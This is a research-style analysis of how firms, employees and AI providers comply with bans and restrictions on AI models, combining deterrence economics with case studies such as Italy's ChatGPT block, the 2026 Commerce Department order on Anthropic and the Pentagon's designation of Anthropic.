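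## What changes when the forbidden tool is very valuable

Inspections, network logs and rewards for informants raise the chance that a firm using a banned model gets caught, but they are less likely to deter the firm if the model is worth a lot to it. Few managers would risk a fine to save a few thousand dollars a year, but a saving of $20 million could tempt even a careful firm.

### Becker's model of deterrence

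The best-known way to weigh the gain against the risk comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Becker treated law-breaking as an ordinary economic choice: people do it when they expect to end up better off than they would by using their time and money in some other way. The expected benefit of an offence is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is how much the offender values a given income. For a prison sentence, f includes the offender's lost earnings and the value they place on their freedom.

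For a firm that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, U drops out and the expected benefit is Y − pf. Such a firm breaks a rule when

gain > detection probability × penalty

Suppose a banned model is worth $20 million a year to a firm, and the authorities have a 25% chance each year of catching and punishing it. Obeying the ban is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds $80 million ($20 million ÷ 0.25). A $50 million penalty has an expected cost of $12.5 million a year, so the firm would be $7.5 million a year better off on average if it broke the rule.

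The gain and the chance of detection must cover the same period. If 25% is the chance of catching the firm within five years, the gain is $100 million and the penalty must exceed $400 million. If only half of detected violations end in a penalty, the required penalty rises from $80 million to $160 million. Half would be a high share by the standards of European data-protection law, where 1.3% of cases end in a fine.

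Doubling the chance of a penalty and halving its size leaves the expected penalty unchanged, but it may still affect how offenders behave. Becker showed that people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of punishment, while people who dislike risk respond more to the size of the punishment. Judges have long believed that certainty deters better than severity. If they are right, Becker's model implies that offenders tend to enjoy risk.

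The model also implies that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy for the government is to catch very few of them and fine those few heavily, because inspectors cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. In practice, a firm cannot lose more than it owns. A company worth $30 million loses no more from an $80 million fine than from a $30 million one. If it has a 25% chance of being fined, its expected loss is at most $7.5 million, which is less than a $20 million gain from breaking the ban. Fines alone may therefore fail to deter a small firm that depends on a very valuable AI model.

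### Substitutes, delay and lost contracts

A firm's gain from breaking a ban is the difference in value between the banned model and the best legal alternative. If the banned model is worth $20 million and a permitted model would do $18 million worth of the same work, the firm gains only $2 million by disobeying, and a penalty of just over $8 million is enough to deter it.

Delay weakens a penalty, because a fine due in five years costs the firm less today than one due now. But a firm that is caught may also lose government contracts or its licence to operate, which adds to the penalty. The table changes one feature of the $20 million example at a time.

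| Situation | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Original example | over $80 million |
| A legal model does $18 million worth of the work | over $8 million |
| The authorities' chance of catching the firm is 5% a year | over $400 million |
| The fine arrives after five years, and the firm discounts future costs by 10% a year | over $129 million |
| A caught firm also loses contracts worth $50 million in profit | over $30 million |

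If a firm stood to lose government contracts worth more than $80 million in profit, the government would not need a fine. A defence supplier could easily have that much to lose, but a retailer that sells nothing to the government has no contracts at risk. Banks and brokers also risk losing their licences. But the threat has to be believable, and a government may hesitate to exclude the only supplier of something it needs.

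Replacing the model costs money too. A firm that has built a banned model into its products might have to spend $15 million rewriting them, and wanting to delay that expense is an extra reason to disobey at first. Some firms would probably break a ban for a few months while they prepared to comply, so a survey soon after the ban could find much more disobedience than one a year later.

### Managers, habits and the evidence on fines

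The model treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but the people who decide rarely pay the fine. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) note in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* that managers who break the law for their company may benefit indirectly through promotions or bonuses. Suppose a banned model would earn a manager a $200,000 bonus, and the manager has a 25% chance of being caught and losing a job worth $500,000. The expected loss is $125,000, which is less than the bonus, so the manager gains by disobeying even if shareholders face a ruinous fine. A compliance officer has the opposite incentive because they get no bonus for money the banned model saves. The same firm might break the rule or over-comply, depending on who makes the decision.

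Many people also obey rules without weighing the gain against the penalty. Becker's full model includes a person's willingness to break the law, which education might reduce, but the simple comparison of gain and penalty leaves it out. When Britain's data-protection regulator tested the country's 1,000 most visited websites, 415 passed without any intervention, although the risk of a fine had been tiny for years. Some may have had no advertising cookies, but others presumably gave up income to comply.

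The evidence that larger fines deter companies is weak. Simpson and colleagues combined the results of studies on how laws, punishments and inspections affect corporate crime. Of the 25 average effects they calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was large. Punishments alone had no consistent effect on companies or individuals. Combinations of measures had a small deterrent effect on both.

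*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) repeated the analysis with 80 effects from 58 studies. Of the measures that governments used singly, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, but this result varied with the type of study.

These reviews don't prove that fines fail. Most of the averages in the 2014 review come from fewer than ten studies, and deterrence may not show up in official records, which count only detected violations. But the studies with the strictest methods tended to find less deterrence, so better research may not strengthen the case for large fines.

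The reviews fit reasonably well with the view in NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. That article adds that potential offenders largely underestimate their chance of getting caught, though most of this research concerns street crime. Deterrence depends on how likely the firm thinks it is to get caught. If managers think a 25% chance is only 5%, the fine needed in the original example rises from $80 million to $400 million. Telling firms that an inspector is coming could do more than raising the fine, as the letters to British websites seem to have done.

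### Rivals who may be cheating

Competition can make a banned tool more valuable. Suppose the model is worth $20 million to a firm while its rivals obey the ban. If the rivals secretly keep using it and cut their prices, the firm also loses sales worth $15 million in profit if it obeys. Breaking the ban is then worth $35 million, and the penalty needed to prevent it rises from $80 million to $140 million.

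A firm can feel this pressure even if it only suspects that its rivals are breaking the rules. Bloomberg's *China's $112 Billion Cargo Gap Shows Peak US Tariff Evasion* (2026) describes Michael Kersey, president of an American lawn mower maker, who receives messages offering ways to import Chinese goods without paying tariffs. His company pays the tariffs, but he suspects that competitors do not, and he sees the offers as a threat to the firm's existence.

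Suspicion of this kind may be common. Three-quarters of the European privacy staff in noyb's survey thought an inspector would find relevant violations at an average company. If managers believe the same about an AI ban, some law-abiding firms may start to cheat, which would make the belief more accurate. Two industries with the same fines and inspectors could therefore have very different rates of compliance.

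Honest competitors can also encourage compliance, because they have a strong reason to report firms that cheat. This works better for tariffs than for AI, since a rival can notice a suspiciously cheap lawn mower in a shop but cannot see which model wrote another company's software.

### What happens to evasion when tariffs rise

Import taxes allow a more direct test of whether evasion rises with the gain from evading, because tax rates differ between products while the customs service and the law are the same. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2003) compared what Hong Kong reported exporting to China with what China reported importing from Hong Kong. The same kind of check revealed the gap in Malaysia's server trade.

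The gap was larger for goods with higher taxes. Each extra percentage point of tax went with about 3% more evasion, so a tax ten points higher would go with roughly a third more. An earlier version of the study, using 1998 data, found that evasion responded more strongly at high tax rates. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2002), NBER's summary of that version, reports that evasion rose dramatically once the tax rate passed its median of 34%.

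Importers also seem to have relabelled goods as similar products with lower taxes. Firms could likewise make small changes to a banned AI model, rename it and argue that the ban no longer covered it.

This is probably the best evidence that a larger gain leads to more disobedience, because the gain varied and researchers could measure the result. They measured missing trade, though, not the share of firms that cheated, and ordinary differences in record-keeping also create gaps. If customs officers inspected highly taxed goods more closely, the response to the gain alone would be stronger than the 3% figure.

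American tariffs on China seem to have had a similar effect. Bloomberg found a gap of $112 billion between the two countries' trade figures for 2025, and the Miami Herald reported that as much as a quarter of China's shipments to the United States may have escaped the tariffs. The gap was far larger than in President Trump's first term, when tariffs were lower. Federal Reserve research from that period attributed nearly two-thirds of such gaps to evasion. Nobody has shown that this proportion still holds, but if it does, about a sixth of the shipments evaded tariffs in 2025.

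Importers also have legal ways to pay less. *Tariff Compliance*, a working paper on measuring evasion, cites an estimate that tariffs on American imports in 2025 were collected at about half the official rates. The reasons included exemptions, a trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, goods already on their way when rates rose, and weak enforcement. A forecaster who attributed the whole shortfall to cheating would badly overstate how much cheating occurred. Similarly, use of a banned model could fall less than expected because many firms had obtained exceptions.

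### Italy's block on ChatGPT

An early test involving AI came at the start of April 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. The order applied to OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, so Italians risked little by getting round it. They could use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the public GitHub activity of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. During the first two working days of the block, Italian programmers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile became about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software. Their release rate then recovered. Three broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and neither did the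 work of programmers who listed no organisation.

On the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 percentage points higher than the study's model predicted, but the increase faded over the next three days. The search index is relative, so it does not measure how many people were searching. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, was about 9% higher during the week.

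The same economists later replaced their first paper with a revision, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a more mixed conclusion. It examined more than 36,000 programmers and found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of their work, except that they closed fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers seemed to produce slightly more without ChatGPT, but that result was fragile once the study allowed for the number of statistical tests. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these programmers proposed, and that result held up. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners code whose faults they couldn't recognise, or it may simply have distracted them.

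A longer study found nearly the opposite. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it ended. Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4% during the block, and the newest quarter's output fell by about 15%. The two studies define output and experience differently, and the shorter one covers only the first four working days, which may be too few for an effect on a programming project to show.

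Bonabi and colleagues checked whether VPNs had distorted their results by repeating the analysis for the first week alone, assuming that few people had started using one by then. That assumption looks doubtful, because the jump in VPN searches came on the first working day. If many programmers did get round the block, losing ChatGPT completely would have reduced output by more than 6.4%.

None of this measures the rate of noncompliance. People may have stopped searching for VPNs because they had found one, as Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest, or because they had switched to another AI tool that was still available, such as Claude, Google's Bard or the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Many employers also forbid VPNs on work computers, so a lot of the evasion may have happened on personal devices. The episode is good evidence that people look for a way round a block almost at once, but we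 can infer little from it about what their employers would do.

### ChatGPT in countries where it was unavailable

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and new users originally needed an internet address and phone number from a permitted country. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether these restrictions kept scientists in the three countries from using ChatGPT. It looked for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before journal review.

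Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues built a text classifier that could recognise this style:

1. They collected thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and asked ChatGPT to polish each one.
2. They trained four standard statistical methods to distinguish the originals from the polished versions by the words they contained.
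3. They averaged the four results, and counted an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the average probability was above 50%.

The classifier was more accurate than two commercial detectors, both on abstracts it had not seen and on a set that included 70 papers whose authors had declared using AI. It flagged 2% to 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT's release, and most of those flags were probably false alarms. Its error rate was not significantly higher for countries without access.

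By August 2023, the classifier flagged 22.3% of preprints from China and 11.1% of those from countries with legal access. Bao and colleagues concluded that the restriction had been ineffective in science. Workarounds were easy because people sold accounts, foreign phone numbers and connections through other countries. A scientist who used one risked little more than losing the account, so Becker's model would predict widespread use even if the benefit was modest. The benefit seems to have been modest, since flagged biomedical preprints attracted slightly more readers but no more citations.

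The higher rate in China does not mean that the restriction increased use. Chinese scientists may have wanted more help with English. To account for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. The countries without access still had a rate about two percentage points higher over the whole study. This makes language a less likely explanation, but China and South Korea differ in other ways, and nobody can observe how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT if it had been legal.

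Some of the text may also have come from other models. AI-written text can be most reliably attributed to ChatGPT in the first ten weeks after its release, when it had no major public rival. There was no significant difference between countries with and without access in those weeks, but the classifier flagged few more abstracts than its usual rate of false alarms would produce, so even a fairly strong effect of the restriction would have been hard to detect. The later gap is clearer but harder to attribute to ChatGPT, particularly after the Chinese company Baidu opened its own chatbot to the public at the end of August 2023.

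The classifier could also miss people who used ChatGPT for programming or data analysis but not for their abstracts. If scientists with legal access did this more often, the comparison would understate their use. Still, China's 22.3% dates from before Baidu's public release and is hard to explain without substantial unauthorised use. The users were scientists rather than companies with legal departments, so the rate is a better guide to shadow AI than to a firm's official decisions.

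### Valuable tools attract more enforcement

Governments tend to watch valuable goods more closely. *The Great Transshipment Scam* (White House, 2026) argues that larger differences between countries' tariffs create opportunities for evasion and have made enforcement much more important. US customs has stepped up checks on importers' accounts linked to companies registered in China and Hong Kong in response to evasion schemes, according to a statement in *$112 Billion in Chinese Goods Slipped Past Trump’s Tariffs Last Year* (The Deep Dive).

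Penalties can also grow with the value of the violation, as US fines for illegal exports do. At black-market prices, a smuggler who buys $10 million of AI chips could make $5 million to $10 million before costs. If the US export agency valued the shipment at $10 million and imposed the maximum fine of $20 million, it would need a 25% to 50% chance of catching the smuggler to make the trade unprofitable. Epoch AI's assumed detection rate is at the bottom of that range, and maximum fines are rare, so it is not surprising that smuggling continued after the controls tightened. The risk of prison probably deters people within reach of American courts more than fines do.

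A banned AI model would also be harder to hide if a firm used it heavily, because more employees would depend on it and it would need more hardware. Suppose the chance of detection is 5% a year for a model worth $2 million and 25% for one worth $20 million. The penalty needed to deter the firm only doubles, from $40 million to $80 million, even though the second model is worth ten times as much.

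A valuable use may not always be visible. A trading firm could run a small model on one server, tell only three people about it and make a large profit. High value also gives a firm more reason to pay for concealment or for lawyers to seek an exception. The net effect of value on compliance therefore depends on whether it makes the use more visible.

### Cheaper AI and legal alternatives

A general fall in AI prices reduces what firms gain by using a banned model mainly to save money. Suppose a company would pay $1 million a year for a banned model and $5 million for a legal one that works equally well. Disobeying the ban saves it $4 million. With a 25% chance of detection, a $16 million penalty would cancel out that gain. If both prices fall by 90% and the company uses the same amount of AI, the gain falls to $400,000 and the penalty needed to offset it falls to $1.6 million. But firms also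 tend to use more AI when it is cheaper, and if the company's use grew tenfold, the gain would return to $4 million.

Prices matter much less when the banned model can do something that no legal model can. A drug company that believed only one model could find a promising compound would not switch to a weaker one just because it was cheaper. Chinese firms that go to some trouble to use Claude presumably care more about its abilities than about saving money. American firms that adopted Chinese models to cut costs should be easier to move to a legal alternative. Forecasts of compliance should therefore account for why firms want the banned model, as well as how many use it.

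Legal models can also catch up with a banned one. If a firm secretly keeps a banned open-weight model, its copy stays the same while legal models improve. Suppose the copy's advantage is worth $20 million in the first year, $10 million in the second and $5 million in the third. If the expected penalty is $15 million a year, the firm has a reason to disobey only in the first year. Governments could reduce the advantage sooner by making sure a good legal substitute is available when the ban begins. But the provider of a hosted model can keep improving it, so a customer who has found a way around the block may have as much reason to disobey in the third year as in the first.

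## What firms have done when AI models were restricted

AI companies have usually obeyed restrictions on their own models quickly, and have sometimes withdrawn more than the rule required. Their customers and their customers' employees have been less compliant. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI cut off Italian users, and Italian searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day afterward. The evidence about providers is also better, because anyone with an account can see that a model has been switched off, while outsiders can't tell whether a firm has stopped using a forbidden model or quietly continues.

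### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic's response to a letter from the US Commerce Department is the fastest on record. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and concerned Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Both products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access. Anthropic objected publicly and disabled both models for all its customers the same day.

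Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Cutting off Americans was over-compliance, since the order did not require it, but it was probably the only way to obey that evening. Anthropic did not restore Fable 5 for Americans alone during the 18 days before the government withdrew the order. Perhaps checking so many users' nationality was impractical, or the company expected the dispute to end soon.

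The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown points to three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department advised that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not already have had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

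Anthropic could have left the models on and made the same argument in court, but its staff would have risked prosecution under export law. The company was already suing the Pentagon, so it was not generally afraid of a fight with the government. The episode is good evidence that a large American provider will obey a direct order from a regulator that is watching it, even if the provider thinks the order is wrong.

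The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, so early accounts of what it required came mostly from Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. Customers could see that the models were no longer available, but nobody outside Anthropic could check whether its foreign employees had also stopped using them. No one has counted the customers who moved to a rival.

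Obeying also gave Anthropic a way to get its products back. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. It withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. The government had imposed the restrictions because researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time.

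A company facing a permanent ban could not hope for such a deal, and might put more effort into lawsuits or into releasing a slightly different model. The 18 days are weak evidence of how long a provider would keep complying if it were losing money every month.

Some providers cooperate without an order. Mayer Brown describes another AI developer that announced new models on the day of the partial exemption and, at the government's request, initially limited them to a small group of partners. A count of formal bans would not include that restriction.

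### Models that companies kept out of Europe

Providers can also avoid breaking a rule by staying out of the market where it applies. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared each model's US release date with its EU and UK dates, then used public sources to judge why some models arrived late or not at all.

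| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies: releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta: releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |

The GovAI study found 68 delays and non-releases. It apparently counted the EU and Britain separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 releases add up to about 68. It tentatively attributes 56 of the cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. If regulation explains the same proportion of cases in both places, it delayed or prevented about 9% of releases in the EU and 6% in Britain.

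Most of these models were not banned. The main obstacle was data-protection law, particularly uncertainty over whether companies could train models on personal data. Some of the withheld models might have been legal and others might have broken the law, so the release dates don't show when companies were obeying the law and when they were over-complying.

Companies stayed away from the EU more often than from Britain, even though the two have similar data-protection laws and the EU is a much bigger market. GovAI attributes this to European regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. The difference suggests that companies respond to enforcement as well as to the text of a law, though a comparison of two places can't prove it.

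The reasons for the delays are less certain than the dates. A company whose product isn't ready may prefer to blame regulators, and researchers who rely on public statements could miss the real reason. A delay may also affect only some users. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, but developers in Europe could build it into their own products from the day of the American release.

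Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. This may be because companies built better legal departments or because the rules became clearer. The figures don't measure whether the roughly 89% of models that reached the EU on time complied with its laws.

### Contractors after the Pentagon's designation

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, contractors had to decide what to do before it was clear exactly what the ban covered. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced on social media that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic.

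The Pentagon followed up with two formal letters, dated 3 March, that designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Both letters were narrower than Hegseth's post, and the government's lawyers later interpreted one of them even more narrowly.

| Statement | What it ruled out for contractors |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any commercial activity with Anthropic, military or not |
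| Designation under a defence procurement law | Anthropic as a supplier or subcontractor for national security systems |
| Designation under the federal supply-chain law | Anthropic's products in performing the Pentagon contracts it covers |
| Government lawyers on the first designation | Anthropic as a formal subcontractor on Pentagon work |

Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, reports the lawyers' position. The lawyers accepted that contractors could use Claude for civilian customers, and could even use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system unless the Pentagon separately instructed them not to. The table's reading of the second designation comes from TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*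 (2026), which four technology trade groups filed in support of Anthropic.

Some contractors seem to have acted on the social media posts alone. The following week, Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cited a CNBC interview with a partner at J2 Ventures, which invests in defence start-ups. The partner said that ten of the firm's companies had backed away from Claude "for defense use cases" and were replacing it. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin, one of the largest military contractors, was also turning to other providers.

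These reports don't establish over-compliance, though they are often taken as examples of it. The J2 companies stopped using Claude for defence work, which the rule at least arguably covered, and the investor did not say they had stopped using it for anything else. Lockheed does so much military work that dropping Claude across the company might have been simpler than separating permitted uses from forbidden ones.

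The lawsuit over the first designation provides better evidence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. Contractors that had built Claude into their products began to review their reliance on it, and many looked for a way to end that reliance. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) work. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they feared being associated with it.

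The FDA is not part of the Pentagon, so the partner gave up more than the Pentagon's designation required. However, the President's instruction covered every agency, and the FDA's parent department had announced that it was disabling Claude, so the partner may have been doing what its customer wanted. The hundred worried customers are weaker evidence, since a firm that raises concerns may keep using the product.

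Anthropic supplied most of these facts, and it needed to show the court that it had suffered harm. The government had little reason to dispute them, because its defence did not depend on how contractors had reacted. TechNet describes terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members who spent weeks trying to work out what the posts meant. The trade groups were also arguing for one side, but their account of the confusion is believable because the official statements differed so much.

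Some over-compliance is very likely. A firm that cut every tie with Anthropic in early March was doing what Hegseth had publicly told it to do, although the designations required much less. A supplier that depends on Pentagon contracts has little to gain by keeping the ties that the designations still allowed. Replacing Claude was also fairly easy for many firms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and rival models could do much of the same work. The episode is therefore a poor guide to what a contractor would do if the banned model had no good substitute.

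Nobody has published what share of contractors dropped Claude, went further than required, or did nothing. Anthropic predicted for a lawsuit that it would lose 50–100% of its Pentagon-related revenue if the full restrictions stood, but that forecast doesn't measure how many contractors complied.

### What the courts decided

Different courts reviewed the two designations and reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation and both social media directives in March, then ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that Hegseth had no legal power to make contractors boycott the company.

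A federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to worry that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

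A contractor that ignored Hegseth's post in March was therefore right about the post but could still have broken the designation that survived. Few firms could have predicted that result. Anyone measuring compliance would also have to specify which version of the rule they meant. A firm that kept Claude only for civilian customers defied the post but broke neither designation, while one that used Claude to perform a Pentagon contract covered by the second designation could have been in breach from March onwards, because no court ever suspended it.

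### How government agencies treated Claude and DeepSeek

Federal agencies moved faster than most contractors could. On the day of the President's post, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the federal purchasing agency suspended it on a shared AI platform. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use the model. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed it from its systems, and Homeland Security's leaders had ordered it blocked on the department's network. State Department staff received an internal message telling them "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

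These documents, which the San Francisco court reviewed, are good evidence that agency leaders obeyed but weaker evidence that employees did, since employees could still have opened Claude on their own phones. The court also found that some of the agencies Anthropic had sued took no relevant action or only temporary measures. Those that did nothing may have been slow or may never have used Claude.

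On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its designation letters, a senior Pentagon official was still negotiating with the company and wrote that the two sides were "very close". By mid-April, according to news reports that the court cites, NASA and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at cybersecurity. The President's directive had been suspended by then, so NASA at least was free to use the model. Even so, the agencies' quick return to Anthropic suggests that obedience to a ban may not last when the banned model can do something valuable that other models can't.

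There is no comparable court record for DeepSeek. Several US states and federal bodies restricted it on government devices in 2025, and the order to civilian agencies followed in October 2026. No agency appears to have published how many copies it found or how many connection attempts it blocked. Because announcements of a ban are easy to find, people may assume that compliance has also been established.

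High compliance would be unsurprising where the rule covers only DeepSeek's app and website on official devices, since the employer controls the devices and employees can use another chatbot instead. The October order is harder to obey because it also covers other companies' products that contain DeepSeek's technology. To measure compliance properly, an auditor would have to ask suppliers which models they use and check some of the answers.

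### Chinese companies and Claude

Anthropic's own ban has been much less effective at blocking access than its response to the June order. In September 2025 it barred Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they were based, from using its services. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* relays a Financial Times report that companies including Ant Financial and ByteDance were still getting access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

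The report shows at most that the ban failed to keep out some large companies. It does not establish how many of their employees had access, whether senior managers approved it, or how much they used it compared with before the ban. Many smaller Chinese companies may have given up, and journalists would have had no reason to write about them. The allegation is plausible because scientists in China used ChatGPT widely when OpenAI did not offer it there, but those scientists were individuals, and a large company has more to lose.

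As in June, Anthropic could not reliably tell who its users were. When the government threatened it with export law in June, it switched off the models for everyone. When it was enforcing its own policy, it kept serving its other customers and accepted that some forbidden ones would get through. A provider's obedience to a government therefore doesn't guarantee that its customers will obey the provider's rules.

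Chinese companies that used Claude against Anthropic's terms also risked less. They could lose their accounts and perhaps face some embarrassment, but American export law would not necessarily apply to them, and no Chinese authority had an obvious reason to punish them.

The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the Chinese company Alibaba later banned its employees from using Claude Code and told them to delete all Claude models. Claude runs on remote servers, so employees presumably had to remove programs and settings rather than the model itself. The ban followed reports that Claude Code contained hidden code that could flag users who were in China or had links to a Chinese AI laboratory. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, said the code was an experiment, begun in March, to prevent account abuse and distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers.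 Anthropic had earlier accused Alibaba of distilling Claude.

Alibaba's decision to forbid Claude Code is weak evidence that some of its staff had been using it after Anthropic barred them, since companies seldom forbid software that nobody uses. The decision may also have been a precaution or a public gesture. Alibaba can enforce a ban more easily than Anthropic can, because it knows who its employees are and controls their computers. It also had its own interest in enforcing the ban, which was to stop a foreign competitor from collecting information about its programmers. Nobody has reported how many employees complied.

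### How many employees use AI against the rules

The largest noncompliance figures for AI come from surveys of employees. The most useful is a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Canale and Soulis report that 58% of employees regularly used AI for work, 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

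The 44% figure may include employees who broke the policy while using an approved chatbot, for example by pasting a confidential contract into it, so it doesn't measure how many use a forbidden model. It also combines people who broke the rule once with people who break it every day. The share who would use one particular banned model is probably lower, because an employee who wants to use AI can usually choose another.

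The 61% presumably refers only to employees who use AI, since the others have no use to hide. If the 44% also refers only to users, and users are the 58% who reported regular use, about a quarter of all employees had broken the rules (0.44 × 0.58 = 26%). The true figure could be higher, because people who hide their AI use from their employer might also hide it from a survey.

Even if the lower figure of 26% is right, nearly every sizeable firm has some employees who break its AI policy. If employees acted independently, a firm with 20 of them would have a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.74^20) of having at least one who breaks it. The true share of firms would be somewhat lower, because colleagues influence one another.

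Companies with something to sell have produced much of the other evidence.

| Survey | Who took part | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 31,000 people | 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools |
| IBM, 2025 | Organisations that had suffered a data breach | One in five reported a breach involving shadow AI |
| A seller of AI-monitoring software | Nearly 10,000 programmers' computing environments | 50.8% of programmers had installed at least one connector that lets an AI agent use other programs |

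Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, who are more likely to buy them if they fear that staff will otherwise bring their own. It also asked where employees got the tool, not whether they were allowed to use it. An employee who uses a personal chatbot account at a company with no AI policy has not disobeyed a ban. Such cases may be common, because only 37% of the organisations in IBM's study had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use.

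IBM sells security products and has a similar interest in alarming results. Its sample includes only organisations that had suffered a breach, so the finding does not mean that shadow AI causes a breach at one organisation in five. IBM also reports that breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of shadow AI, but careless organisations may have both more shadow AI and worse security in general.

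The figures on programmers have the advantage of coming from their computers rather than their answers. But buyers of monitoring software may have more to monitor than others, and some of the connectors were presumably approved. None of the three surveys measures how often employees disobey a clear ban.

The interviews at Australian infrastructure organisations are more relevant because these employers are heavily regulated. Nearly all of them reported widespread unapproved use. One manager estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" did it, and another admitted having used an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also found that unapproved use continued after employers had introduced official tools. This suggests that offering a legal substitute might not solve the problem, although the official tools may have been worse than the chatbots they were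 meant to replace.

The 80–90% estimate was one manager's guess. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues recruited their 32 interviewees, from 27 organisations, through professional networks and do not claim that the sample is representative. Managers may not know what front-line staff do, or may exaggerate a problem that they want money to fix. The use they described was also fairly mild, mostly employees typing questions into public chatbots. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had let an unapproved AI agent act on its own or control safety-critical equipment.

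Some employers have banned generative AI tools outright. Samsung did so in 2023, after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether the ban worked. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which a ban leaves an employer with almost as much risk as its ordinary precautions would. That result depends on assumptions about how employees behave, so it doesn't show what they actually did.

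### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen job candidates with automated tools to commission a yearly audit for racial and gender bias, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law restricts how firms use a kind of AI but doesn't ban it. Outsiders can check compliance much as they check websites' cookie notices.

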